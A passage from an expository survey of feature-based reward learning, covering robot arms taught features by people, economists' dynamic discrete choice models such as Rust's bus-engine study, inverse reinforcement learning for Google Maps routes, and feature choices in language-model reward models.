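where P(s ≻ s′) is the Bradley-Terry probability that s ranks above s′, with the feature φ in place of the reward. The first sum covers pairs from the same trace, with the earlier state s first. It makes the feature fall along each trace, but it would allow one trace to start at 5 and another at 50, even though both start directly above the laptop. The second sum prevents this. It covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces, and it is smallest when the two values in each pair are equal. A pair with equal values adds 1.39 to this sum before multiplication by λ, and a pair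 whose values differ by 3 adds 3.10. The experiments used λ = 10 because there are far fewer of these pairs. Ten traces provide 90 of them, compared with about 4,650 ordered pairs.

Some features don't fall steadily from their highest value to their lowest along any convenient path. For these, the person can state that a trace starts or ends at, say, 30% of the feature's range.

### How well people taught features

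Someone familiar with the algorithm first taught six features on a real arm:

| Feature | What it measures | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the cup above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | How far the cup tilts from upright | 20 |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | 20 |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop in a new place during testing | 40 |
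| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, extending further in front than to the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Closeness to either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, to the line between them | 40 |

The network's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects. For the cup's tilt, the input was the gripper's orientation instead. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 states drawn evenly from everywhere the arm could reach, including many far from any trace. They divided the error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means training did not reduce the error.

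The learned features had much lower errors than untrained networks, and the errors fell as the number of traces grew. The table and laptop features were already good with four traces. The network learned only the general shape of the between-objects feature from an input of 27 numbers, but it also captured the detail when the researchers cut the input to the nine that matter.

A network that learns a single feature can rely on spurious features of its input, just as a reward model can. When the input contained both positions and orientation (36 numbers), the proxemics feature and the one with the moved laptop became significantly worse. An automatic test picked the right group of inputs about 85% of the time, but when the test picked the wrong group, the learned feature got worse. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the group themselves.

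The researchers then tested whether novices could teach features. Because of the pandemic, they ran the study in simulation, where 12 people from the campus community, all with a technical background, dragged the robot arm with a mouse. After practising on another feature, each person gave ten traces for each of the table, laptop and proxemics features. The features they taught had far lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), but with only 12 participants this is weak evidence that novices teach as well as experts. The best teachers were more certain that the robot had learned the right feature, even before they saw the result.

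### Taught features against deep IRL

The experiments compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from demonstrations. In the easier setting, the robot had two known features and was missing a third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and no weight to the other known feature. The deep network also received the known features, along with the 27 positions.

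When an expert taught the features on the real arm, FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the deep network's at every amount of data, from one trace or demonstration to ten. More demonstrations did not consistently improve the deep network's reward. Over 100 pairs of start and goal positions, the paths that the robot planned with FERL's reward were also better under the true reward.

FERL still performed better when novices taught the missing feature in the simulator (p < 0.0001). In the harder setting, the robot started with no features and had to learn one, two or three before combining them.

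| Setting | Teacher of the features | FERL compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | Expert | More accurate reward and better paths |
| One feature missing | Novices | More accurate reward |
| Whole reward | Expert | More accurate reward, but better paths only with two or three features |
| Whole reward | Novices | No reliable difference |

In the first two rows, the robot used one learned feature and computed the rest of the reward from exact features. In the last row, the reward combined up to three imperfect learned features and no exact ones. Bobu and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to noise in the novices' features, and expect better results from people who can guide a real arm.

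FERL's advantage came at least partly from the content of the taught features, not just from its linear reward having few weights to learn. When a linear reward was fitted to up to ten random features instead, it did consistently worse than the deep network.

### How fair was the comparison?

FERL received traces plus a few corrections or demonstrations, while the deep network received only demonstrations. The deep network received more states in total, but the main difference was the kind of information each method received. From a trace, the robot learns that one particular quantity matters and how it varies, whereas a demonstration combines everything the person cares about in one path.

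Traces also cover situations that good demonstrations avoid. A trace for the laptop feature starts directly above the laptop, where a careful demonstrator would never take the cup. The error on 10,000 evenly spread states weights such places the same as any others, which favors FERL because its traces include them. The quality of the planned paths depends less on these places, and FERL's advantage on that measure was less consistent.

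The true reward also helped FERL because it was a weighted sum of exactly the features that people taught. FERL could therefore represent it as long as the network learned those features well. The experiments did not test a reward that combined features nonlinearly or depended on a feature that nobody taught.

Other choices in the comparisons with novices favoured the deep network. An expert gave its demonstrations on the real arm, varying the start and goal positions and devoting some demonstrations to each feature, while the novices had to use a mouse. However, the novices supplied only the traces, and an expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights.

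The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. At home, a robot's owner would have to identify the missing feature herself and find movements along which it rises or falls. Bobu and colleagues note that this may be hard for an abstract quality such as comfort, and cumbersome for a strict limit that applies on only one side of a boundary. The study therefore shows that people with a technical background can teach a feature someone has described to them, but not that they can identify the feature themselves.

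### Learning without naming features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, teach a robot what a person wants without a preset list of features. The robot trains several neural networks to give the person's demonstrations, corrected paths and preferred paths higher rewards than nearby alternatives. In simulations and a user study, this method learned tasks more accurately than existing ones, particularly when the person wanted something unexpected. It avoids the problem of an incomplete list, but the networks have to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the same data.

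Similarity questions separate these two problems without requiring anyone to name a feature. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues show a person three robot behaviours and ask which two are most alike. Two paths with different shapes can be alike in every respect the person cares about, so the answers indicate which differences the robot can ignore. A network learns to place similar behaviours close together, and the robot then learns a reward from that representation. In simulation and a user study, these representations worked better in new situations than those learned from task data alone or without human input. The researchers still describe them as far from perfect.

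### Features that the demonstrations leave undetermined

A robot can also have the right feature and still not learn its weight. Someone who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, even though she cares about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

P(c) ∝ exp( Σ β_i w_i Φ_i(c) )

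Here β_i measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. Only the product β_i·w_i affects the probability. If this product is close to zero, we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the feature (w_i = 0) or didn't attend to it (β_i = 0).

The method looks for features whose values vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide how much variation is normal, it simulates demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features. It then computes which subset the real person most likely neglected. Four features have 16 subsets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then states, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

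When the robot learns from the combined data, it gives the named feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features.

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm in three ways. It asked for demonstrations without guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. The named feature was always correct, and participants knew all four objectives from the start, so the study did not test the detection step.

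The reward of the paths the robot selected rose by 0.021 when the feature was named, fell by 0.018 without guidance, and fell by 0.016 after a display of the robot's behaviour. These changes are fractions of the full range of rewards among the test paths. But only the named-feature condition used separate values of β for old and new demonstrations. When the researchers treated all demonstrations alike, the reward in that condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two. When they used separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

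The benefit therefore depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. The explanation justified that weighting, because the robot could assume that people had attended to the named feature. Participants said they had emphasised this feature, and they controlled the others less tightly. They often misidentified the problem after watching the robot's behaviour. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it.

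### Asking for comparisons instead

Giving new demonstrations requires people to repeat a task they have already found difficult. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* instead asks them for comparisons about the poorly covered features. Merker and colleagues measured its largest gain over standard active learning, 30.8%, after four questions in one simulated setting. Averaged over all 20 settings, the gain was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

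In their user study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, about simulated paths of a robot arm carrying coffee. The study varied whether the robot used its knowledge of the poorly covered features to choose questions, and whether it told people which feature to focus on. Both significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). When told which feature to focus on, people also found the questions easier to answer and reported a lower workload, though they did not significantly prefer any of the four versions.

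In simulation with one poorly covered feature, the explanations improved the reward over the first few questions, but it then got worse. If people consider only the distance to the laptop, their answers give no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant in the user study raised the same problem, saying they were unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

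Participants found comparisons much less physically demanding than demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons with explanations and 31.7 for the guided demonstrations in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons (17.4 against 24.2), but this difference was not significant with 12 people in each group.

As in the study with demonstrations, the robot received the correct list of poorly covered features, so these results show what good questions can achieve when that list is correct. In the simulations, the robot had to identify these features itself and sometimes flagged one that the demonstrations had covered well. It then discarded a correct estimate of that feature's weight and needed several answers to recover it.

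## Records of real choices: drivers, travellers and firms

In the robot studies, researchers told people which preference to express, so they could check what the robot had learned. They can't do this with company records and GPS traces, because the people in them made decisions for their own reasons. Researchers can only test whether a reward predicts further decisions and judge whether its weights are plausible. Economists have taken this approach since the 1980s in a field called dynamic discrete choice, where they fit rewards, which they call utilities, to sequences of recorded decisions.

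### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is a founding study of the field. It examines the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to replace or keep each bus's engine. Rust used ten years of records for 104 buses, a total of 8,156 monthly observations.

The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The rewards are negative costs:

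keep: −c(x) + ε₀

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

RC is the cost of a rebuilt engine, and c(x) is the monthly cost of running a bus, including the goodwill lost when it breaks down. In the simplest version, c(x) is proportional to x, so the reward is linear in two features: whether Zurcher replaces the engine, and the mileage on an engine he keeps. The ε terms stand for everything Zurcher knew and Rust didn't, such as a driver's report or a full workshop. Rust assumed they are independent from month to month and follow an extreme value distribution. Zurcher's choices then follow the Boltzmann model at every step.

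The records determine RC and c(x) only relative to the typical size of ε. Rust converted them to dollars using Zurcher's figures for the cost of a replacement ($7,513 for the 1975 buses). On this scale, the monthly cost of a 1975 bus rises by $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. The monthly cost of newer buses rises more than twice as fast. This would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines about 57,600 miles earlier, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

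### What the functional form contributes

Rust tried several formulas for c(x). He tested each one both for a manager who plans ahead (a monthly discount factor of 0.9999) and for one who considers only the current month (a discount factor of 0). The table gives the log-likelihood of Zurcher's decisions about the 1975 buses, where a value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Cost function | Free numbers in c(x) | Plans ahead | Short-sighted |
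|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | −163.6 | −165.5 |
| Square root | 1 | −163.4 | −164.1 |
| Quadratic | 2 | −163.4 | −163.8 |
| Cubic | 3 | −162.9 | −163.0 |
| Any function of mileage | 90 | −138.6 | −138.6 |

The last row fits best, but it uses so many free numbers that a statistical test could not reject any of the shorter formulas. The shorter formulas fit about equally well, but their predictions differ above 300,000 miles, where Rust had very few observations. In that range, the cubic formula makes replacement rapidly more likely, while the quadratic one makes it less likely after 350,000 miles. When Rust asked Zurcher which curve best described his practice, Zurcher picked the linear and square-root versions, in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7% or 8%.

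The evidence that Zurcher planned ahead also depends on the cost formula. With a linear cost, the forward-looking version fits better by 1.9 (p = 0.053). The advantage shrinks to 0.1 with a cubic cost and disappears when the cost can be any function of mileage. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw mileage data and obtained p = 0.078 with a linear cost.

A stronger argument against the short-sighted version is that its cost estimates are implausible. A manager who considers only the current month would rarely spend $7,513 on an engine unless the old one was about to cost thousands of dollars that month. The short-sighted version can therefore explain the replacements only if the estimated monthly cost rises by about $70 per 5,000 miles instead of $1.70.

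The two versions predict the same number of engine replacements at the price Zurcher faced, but the short-sighted version predicts more replacements at low prices and fewer at high ones. Engine prices had barely changed over the period, so past purchases alone could not show how demand depends on price.

Rust also tested for missing features. If the ε terms are independent over time, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's once the mileage is known. The 1975 buses passed this test (p = 0.15), but the newer ones failed it (p = 0.004). Rust suggests that lasting differences between buses may explain the failure. Like the robot's confidence estimate, the test can show that something is missing but not what it is.

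### Predictions after a policy change

Economists usually estimate a reward to predict what people would do under a new tax or subsidy. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out which of these predictions the data can support when many rewards explain the same decisions.

Two such rewards differ by a shaping change. A fixed fee changes both by the same known amount, which does not alter this difference, so they still predict the same behaviour. Cutting one cost by a percentage can make their predictions diverge, because the two rewards may contain different estimates of that cost, and 10% of each is then a different amount. Predictions also generally diverge when the policy changes how states follow one another.

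Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. Researchers cannot recover its entry cost, its fixed running cost and the scrap value of its assets all at once, so they usually set one of them to zero. If they wrongly set the running cost to zero, the firm looks more profitable than it is. They must then overestimate the entry cost and scrap value to explain why it doesn't enter more often. A subsidy that covers a percentage of the entry cost is then far too large in the model, which exaggerates how many firms would enter and leave. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can be negative. Cutting a negative cost by 10% makes entry more expensive, so the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

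The same problem arises with American landowners' decisions about whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land prices to test this assumption and rejected it. Their model and Scott's predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict different responses to a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, in some cases in opposite directions.

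Restricting the reward to a few features can determine such predictions, just as three features made the reward unique in the firm-investment model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that these restrictions determine most published predictions about changes in market volatility, if the restrictions are correct.

### One model in two fields

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that the standard economic model is nearly identical to maximum-entropy IRL. The main difference is how the two fields explain randomness in choices. Economists attribute it to features that the decision-maker sees and the researcher doesn't, while IRL researchers usually treat it as part of the policy. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues, 2021) applies the economists'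 interpretation to drivers in a city and proves that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of its model.

Rawat and Rust also give an example of why a good fit is weak evidence. A researcher can set the reward for each action in each state to the logarithm of how often people choose it there. This reward reproduces their behaviour perfectly, but it only restates what they did and can fail to predict what they do when the environment changes.

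The two fields now share many methods, including neural networks for large state spaces, but economists mostly want to predict the effects of policies, while IRL researchers mostly want to train agents.

### Taxi drivers

Route choice suits IRL because drivers leave detailed records and each turn leads to a known road. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their linear reward used features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Rawat and Rust report that the model was nearly 80% accurate on held-out routes. The original study measured the share of each route's distance that the model predicted correctly, which is a more lenient test than matching the whole route.

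In a linear model of this kind, a road segment has the same reward wherever the driver is going. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) let the reward depend on the destination and other circumstances of the trip. A linear model could also do this, but it would need a separate feature for each combination of road and circumstance, and the number of features can grow exponentially.

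Like GAIL, Zhao and Liang's method derives the reward from a neural network that learns to distinguish real routes from generated ones. In preliminary tests without information about the destination, the generated routes could loop and never reach it. With this information, the method predicted the routes of Shanghai taxis better than conventional choice models.

### Three kinds of reward in Google Maps

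*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest comparison of reward classes. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described it as the largest published real-world application of IRL. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips over a road network with 200 million states. The features they listed included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

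They compared three kinds of reward, each with separate parameters for each region of the world. The first was linear in the listed features, and the second was a neural network with the same inputs. The third gave every road segment its own weight, like the one-feature-per-cell rewards on the grid. A penalty on the absolute size of these weights kept them close to zero unless the data supported a larger value.

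The accuracy figures below are the share of trips in nine test cities where the predicted route exactly matched the driver's. The parameter counts are for the whole world.

| Reward | Parameters | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | none learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
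| One weight per segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus segment weights | about 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the neural network beat the linear reward by only 0.7 points, while segment weights beat it by 3.7. Only segment weights can distinguish segments with identical listed features, which suggests that the main limitation was the list of features rather than the weighted sum. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the network had only two hidden layers of 18 units, and a larger one might have done better.

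The choice of reward mattered more than the choice among the better algorithms. With the combined reward, the three most accurate algorithms differed by at most 0.5 points for cars. The best of them considers every possible continuation for a limited number of steps and assumes the best route after that. Worldwide, it exactly matched 49.6% of car routes, compared with 42.8% for hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%.

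Results were less uniform on other measures. In the nine cities, the average overlap between predicted and actual car routes rose only from 68% with hand-tuned penalties to 71% with the combined reward. Segment weights alone also gave the drivers' actual routes a much lower probability than the neural network did. The average negative log-likelihood was 26.7 for segment weights and 3.6 for the network. The rewards may have been too large in scale, which would make the model overconfident without changing the best route.

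### What the segment weights captured

Barnes and colleagues looked at the segments with the largest weights. In Nottingham, the map data marked a useful road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the hand-tuned reward sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The learned weight gave the gated segment a large bonus, which cancelled the error. In Spokane, flexible posts blocked a stretch that the map showed as drivable, and the learned weight gave it a large penalty. A third case, in Syracuse, was similar to the one in Nottingham, except that the road was occasionally closed.

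No listed feature contained this information, and a designer would be unlikely to think of adding one for a gate that is always open. But the weights corrected mistakes in the map, so they don't reveal what drivers value. Anyone who read the Nottingham weight as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that road. If the owner started closing the gate, the bonus would send drivers to a dead end until new trips corrected the weight. These were also the most extreme weights in their regions, so they don't show what a typical segment weight captures.

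The trips may not be a neutral record of preferences either. They come from people navigating with Google Maps, so some drivers may have taken a road because the app suggested it.

### Transfer to new roads and conditions

Barnes and colleagues split their training and test trips by date, so both sets covered the same road network. This is a fair test for an app that will keep serving those roads, and it favours segment weights because many test trips use segments that also appear in the training data. A new road would have no training data, so its weight would stay at zero and the prediction would depend entirely on the listed features.

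Barnes and colleagues also tested the reward learned in each region on other regions, and accuracy dropped. They attribute the drop to local preferences and cite it as a reason not to train in one small area and use the result worldwide. Segment weights cannot transfer between regions because each belongs to a single segment. The experiment did not compare how well linear and neural network rewards transfer.

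In Shanghai, Zhao and Liang's neural reward kept its advantage over conventional models for destinations missing from the training data. This shows that a flexible reward can carry over to new trips on the same roads. Rawat and Rust attribute the success partly to the aim of matching recorded routes rather than predicting behaviour under changed conditions. As with CR-IRL, the learned reward could also include long-run consequences that would be wrong if the road network changed.

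Field experiments provide a more demanding test, because researchers can fit a model to the control group and then predict how the treatment group will respond to a change that the control group did not experience. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which such predictions were accurate. Todd and Wolpin (2006) studied a school subsidy in Mexico. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used neural networks to estimate readers' rewards from the text of serialised fiction. To separate the value of the current chapter from that of later ones, they assumed that readers who quit receive a reward of zero. Their study shows that a neural reward can predict responses to a new policy, but it relied on this assumption, which they could not confirm from reading records alone.

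## Language-model reward models: fixed representations, named criteria and learned features

Drivers' routes come with measured features such as distance and speed limit, but a written answer does not. Developers of reward models for text therefore take their features from a language model that has already learned to predict text. They feed it the prompt x followed by the response y and remove the layer that would predict the next word. This leaves the hidden state, a vector of numbers that the network computes at the last word. A new final layer turns this vector into a score:

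r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If developers freeze the network, these entries are a fixed list of features, and the comparisons determine only their 4,096 weights. Unlike a designer's list, this one comes from pretraining, and most of its entries have no known meaning. If developers train the whole network, the comparisons change the features too.

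### Frozen and trained networks

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared the two approaches on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from a large collection, then tested on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two unfamiliar datasets. These were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between answers to set questions. The frozen network had a small nonlinear final part, so it could combine its fixed features in more ways than a weighted sum allows.

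| Network | Comparisons | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Frozen | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Trained | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Trained | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Trained, with text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Trained, with text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Using ten times as many comparisons did not improve the frozen network's performance on familiar data, as one would expect if approximation error was limiting it, while the trained network gained 3.3 points. The frozen network also performed worst on unfamiliar data, although by a smaller margin than on familiar data.

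The last two rows show Yang and colleagues' method. A new final layer starts with random weights, and training through it can distort useful pretrained features. The method therefore keeps the original word-predicting layer and trains it to reproduce the preferred responses, while the new layer learns the reward from the same hidden state. The total loss is (1 − α) times the reward loss plus α times the text loss, so the features have to stay useful for writing text. On HHH-Alignment, this method did better with 40,000 comparisons than ordinary training with 400,000.

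They also tested the learned rewards under optimisation. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. It labelled 20,000 comparisons for training and later scored the results. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the learned reward picks one. With a 7-billion-parameter learned reward model and up to 405 responses, the true score of the chosen response rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. Under reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward models, the true scores began to fall early in training while the learned rewards kept rising.

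Later results depend on the size of the model. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with two newer Llama models but froze only some of the parameters. None of the models in the table had been trained on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning.

| Size | Method | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Trained | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
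| 8 billion | Partly frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| 8 billion | Trained, with text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| 8 billion | GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| 3 billion | Trained | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3 billion | Partly frozen | 63.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 billion | Trained, with text loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| 3 billion | GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

Partial freezing and the text loss both improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for the larger model and reduced it for the smaller one. GRAM was the most accurate on this data at both sizes. It takes both responses as input and predicts the letter A or B for the better one, without a scoring layer. Before training on preferences, it learns to generate pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no labels.

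This practice lets the network learn features without using up comparisons. In a test on summaries with 5,000 labelled comparisons, a model without practice reached 56.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 67.4% when the practice data contained no summaries and 74.7% when it contained only summaries.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, control how far the features may move by adding a penalty λ‖φ(x, y) − φ₀(x, y)‖² to the training loss, averaged over the words of the response, where φ₀ is the hidden state of a frozen copy of the model. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large λ effectively freezes the features. A weaker model with 1 to 2 billion parameters labelled the comparisons used to train a model with 8 billion. This imitates people supervising an AI system that is more capable than they are.

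The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods. In one case, it raised the learner's advantage over its weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 points to 4.4. Another learner with the penalty beat its teacher on familiar data but did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on that same unfamiliar dataset. The labels were imperfect, so drifting features may not be the only reason for poor transfer.

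A frozen network can still be enough if it already contains the right information. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) produced strong reward models for image captions by training only a linear layer on a frozen vision-language model, with altered captions as the worse options.

### Named attributes

The entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret, so some developers first convert them into named scores. The best-known example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It scores each response on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of a frozen hidden state, fitted to ratings from eight datasets by ordinary linear regression. A small second network, the gate, uses the prompt to assign each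 attribute a weight, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

For any one prompt, the final score is still a weighted sum of hidden-state entries, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. But its weights must be a combination of the 19 attribute vectors, so the hypothesis space for that prompt has at most 19 dimensions instead of 4,096. ArmoRM can also use different weights for different prompts, which an ordinary final layer can't do, so its hypothesis space is larger in that respect.

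ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6. A reward model with 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM was more accurate than the ordinary model on difficult chat comparisons (76.8% against 65.1%), reasoning (97.3% against 86.4%) and safety (92.2% against 87.8%), but less accurate on easier chat (96.9% against 99.4%).

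ArmoRM's network had already learned from preference data before Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze it, so these results are consistent with the poor performance of Gemma's frozen network. ArmoRM also used ratings and ten sets of comparisons to fit its new parts. Without results from an ordinary final layer trained on the same data, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the named attributes.

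If people's comparisons reflect a criterion that is not among the 19, the gate can only shift weight to attributes that correlate with it. The resulting score may predict the comparisons well, but a language model optimised against it would be trained towards those attributes rather than the missing criterion. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM's accuracy on comparisons, but not its effect on a language model trained with it.

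### Length

Length is the most familiar spurious feature in language-model rewards. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and people often prefer them for that reason, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A language model trained on that reward then writes more than necessary.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. Because the gate's weights cannot be negative, it could not cancel this effect by giving verbosity a negative weight. They therefore corrected each attribute score r_i before it reached the gate:

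r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbosity

They chose λ_i to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, so the correction depends on that dataset. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, so that λ = 0.6 removes the correlation. In a new dataset where their correlation is 0.2, the corrected helpfulness score has a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity, and the reward favours short answers.

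A score that correlates with length isn't necessarily wrong. A complete answer to a complicated question has to be longer than an incomplete one, so removing all correlation with length can also remove credit for completeness. Some people also like long answers, so length belongs in their reward.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the items as features in a linear reward:

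r(x, y) = Σ w_j·c_j(x, y)

Each c_j records whether the response meets criterion j, and w_j is the criterion's weight. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case with one criterion, where c_1 is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. With more criteria, developers can also apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no single check is enough to tell whether a response is good.

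The feature list is fixed for each prompt but can change completely between prompts. Whoever writes the rubric has to think of everything that matters. The harm from omitting a criterion depends on how it relates to the listed ones.

Suppose a rubric awards 0.25 for each of four facts that an answer should contain. The reference model gives a short, accurate answer with three of the facts 90% of the time, and an answer with all four facts and an invented claim the other 10%. The first answer scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The table shows how often the trained model would give the answer with the invented claim, according to the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty (a larger η means a weaker penalty).

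| Rubric | η | Answers with the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 10 | 58% |
| Four facts | 20 | 94% |
| Four facts, and no invented claims | 10 | 10% |
| Four facts, and no invented claims (double weight) | 10 | 2% |

In the third row, the new item only offsets the advantage of the fourth fact, so training doesn't change the share of invented claims. The item would need more weight to reduce that share. If invented claims were equally common in three-fact and four-fact answers, their share would stay at 10% even under the original rubric. Optimisation therefore worsens performance on an omitted criterion when violating it helps to satisfy the listed ones.

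Rubrics often reward long answers without mentioning length. If every item gives credit for including something, extra text can raise the score but rarely lowers it.

Rewarding only a correct final answer does not account for the quality of the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that adds rubric items to penalise faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining answer checks for problems with definite solutions and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

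### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for readable features inside the network, so nobody has to write a list. It converts a hidden state h into a much longer vector z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs h from the few active entries:

h ≈ Σ z_i·f_i

Each f_i is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry and give it a label such as "negation or disagreement". Training the autoencoder requires no preference data.

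*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places a pretrained autoencoder inside a reward model and computes the score from the autoencoder's feature activations z instead of the model's hidden state h. This lets researchers trace each score to a few features without collecting separate ratings for named attributes.

The full list of features is longer than the list it replaces, but each response activates only a small fraction of them. If 50 of 65,000 features are active, a developer can read the 50 terms that produced the score. But optimisation may lead to responses that activate other features, whose weights nobody has examined. The autoencoder also reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, so the reward cannot depend on a criterion that affects only the part z fails to capture.

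### A few weights per person

Developers also restrict rewards so that they can learn an individual's preferences from very little data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train one network to produce d features for everyone and give each person h their own weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

Training uses comparisons from many people, each with an anonymous identifier, to fit the features and weights together. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only d weights are learned. Fitting these weights is a logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima.

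To know the true rewards, Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words came from the prompt. The network learned 32 features from the comparisons of 60 raters, without being given the 13 properties. The researchers then tested the network on 500 new raters. A single reward model for everyone predicted these raters' choices 62.6% of the time.

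| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

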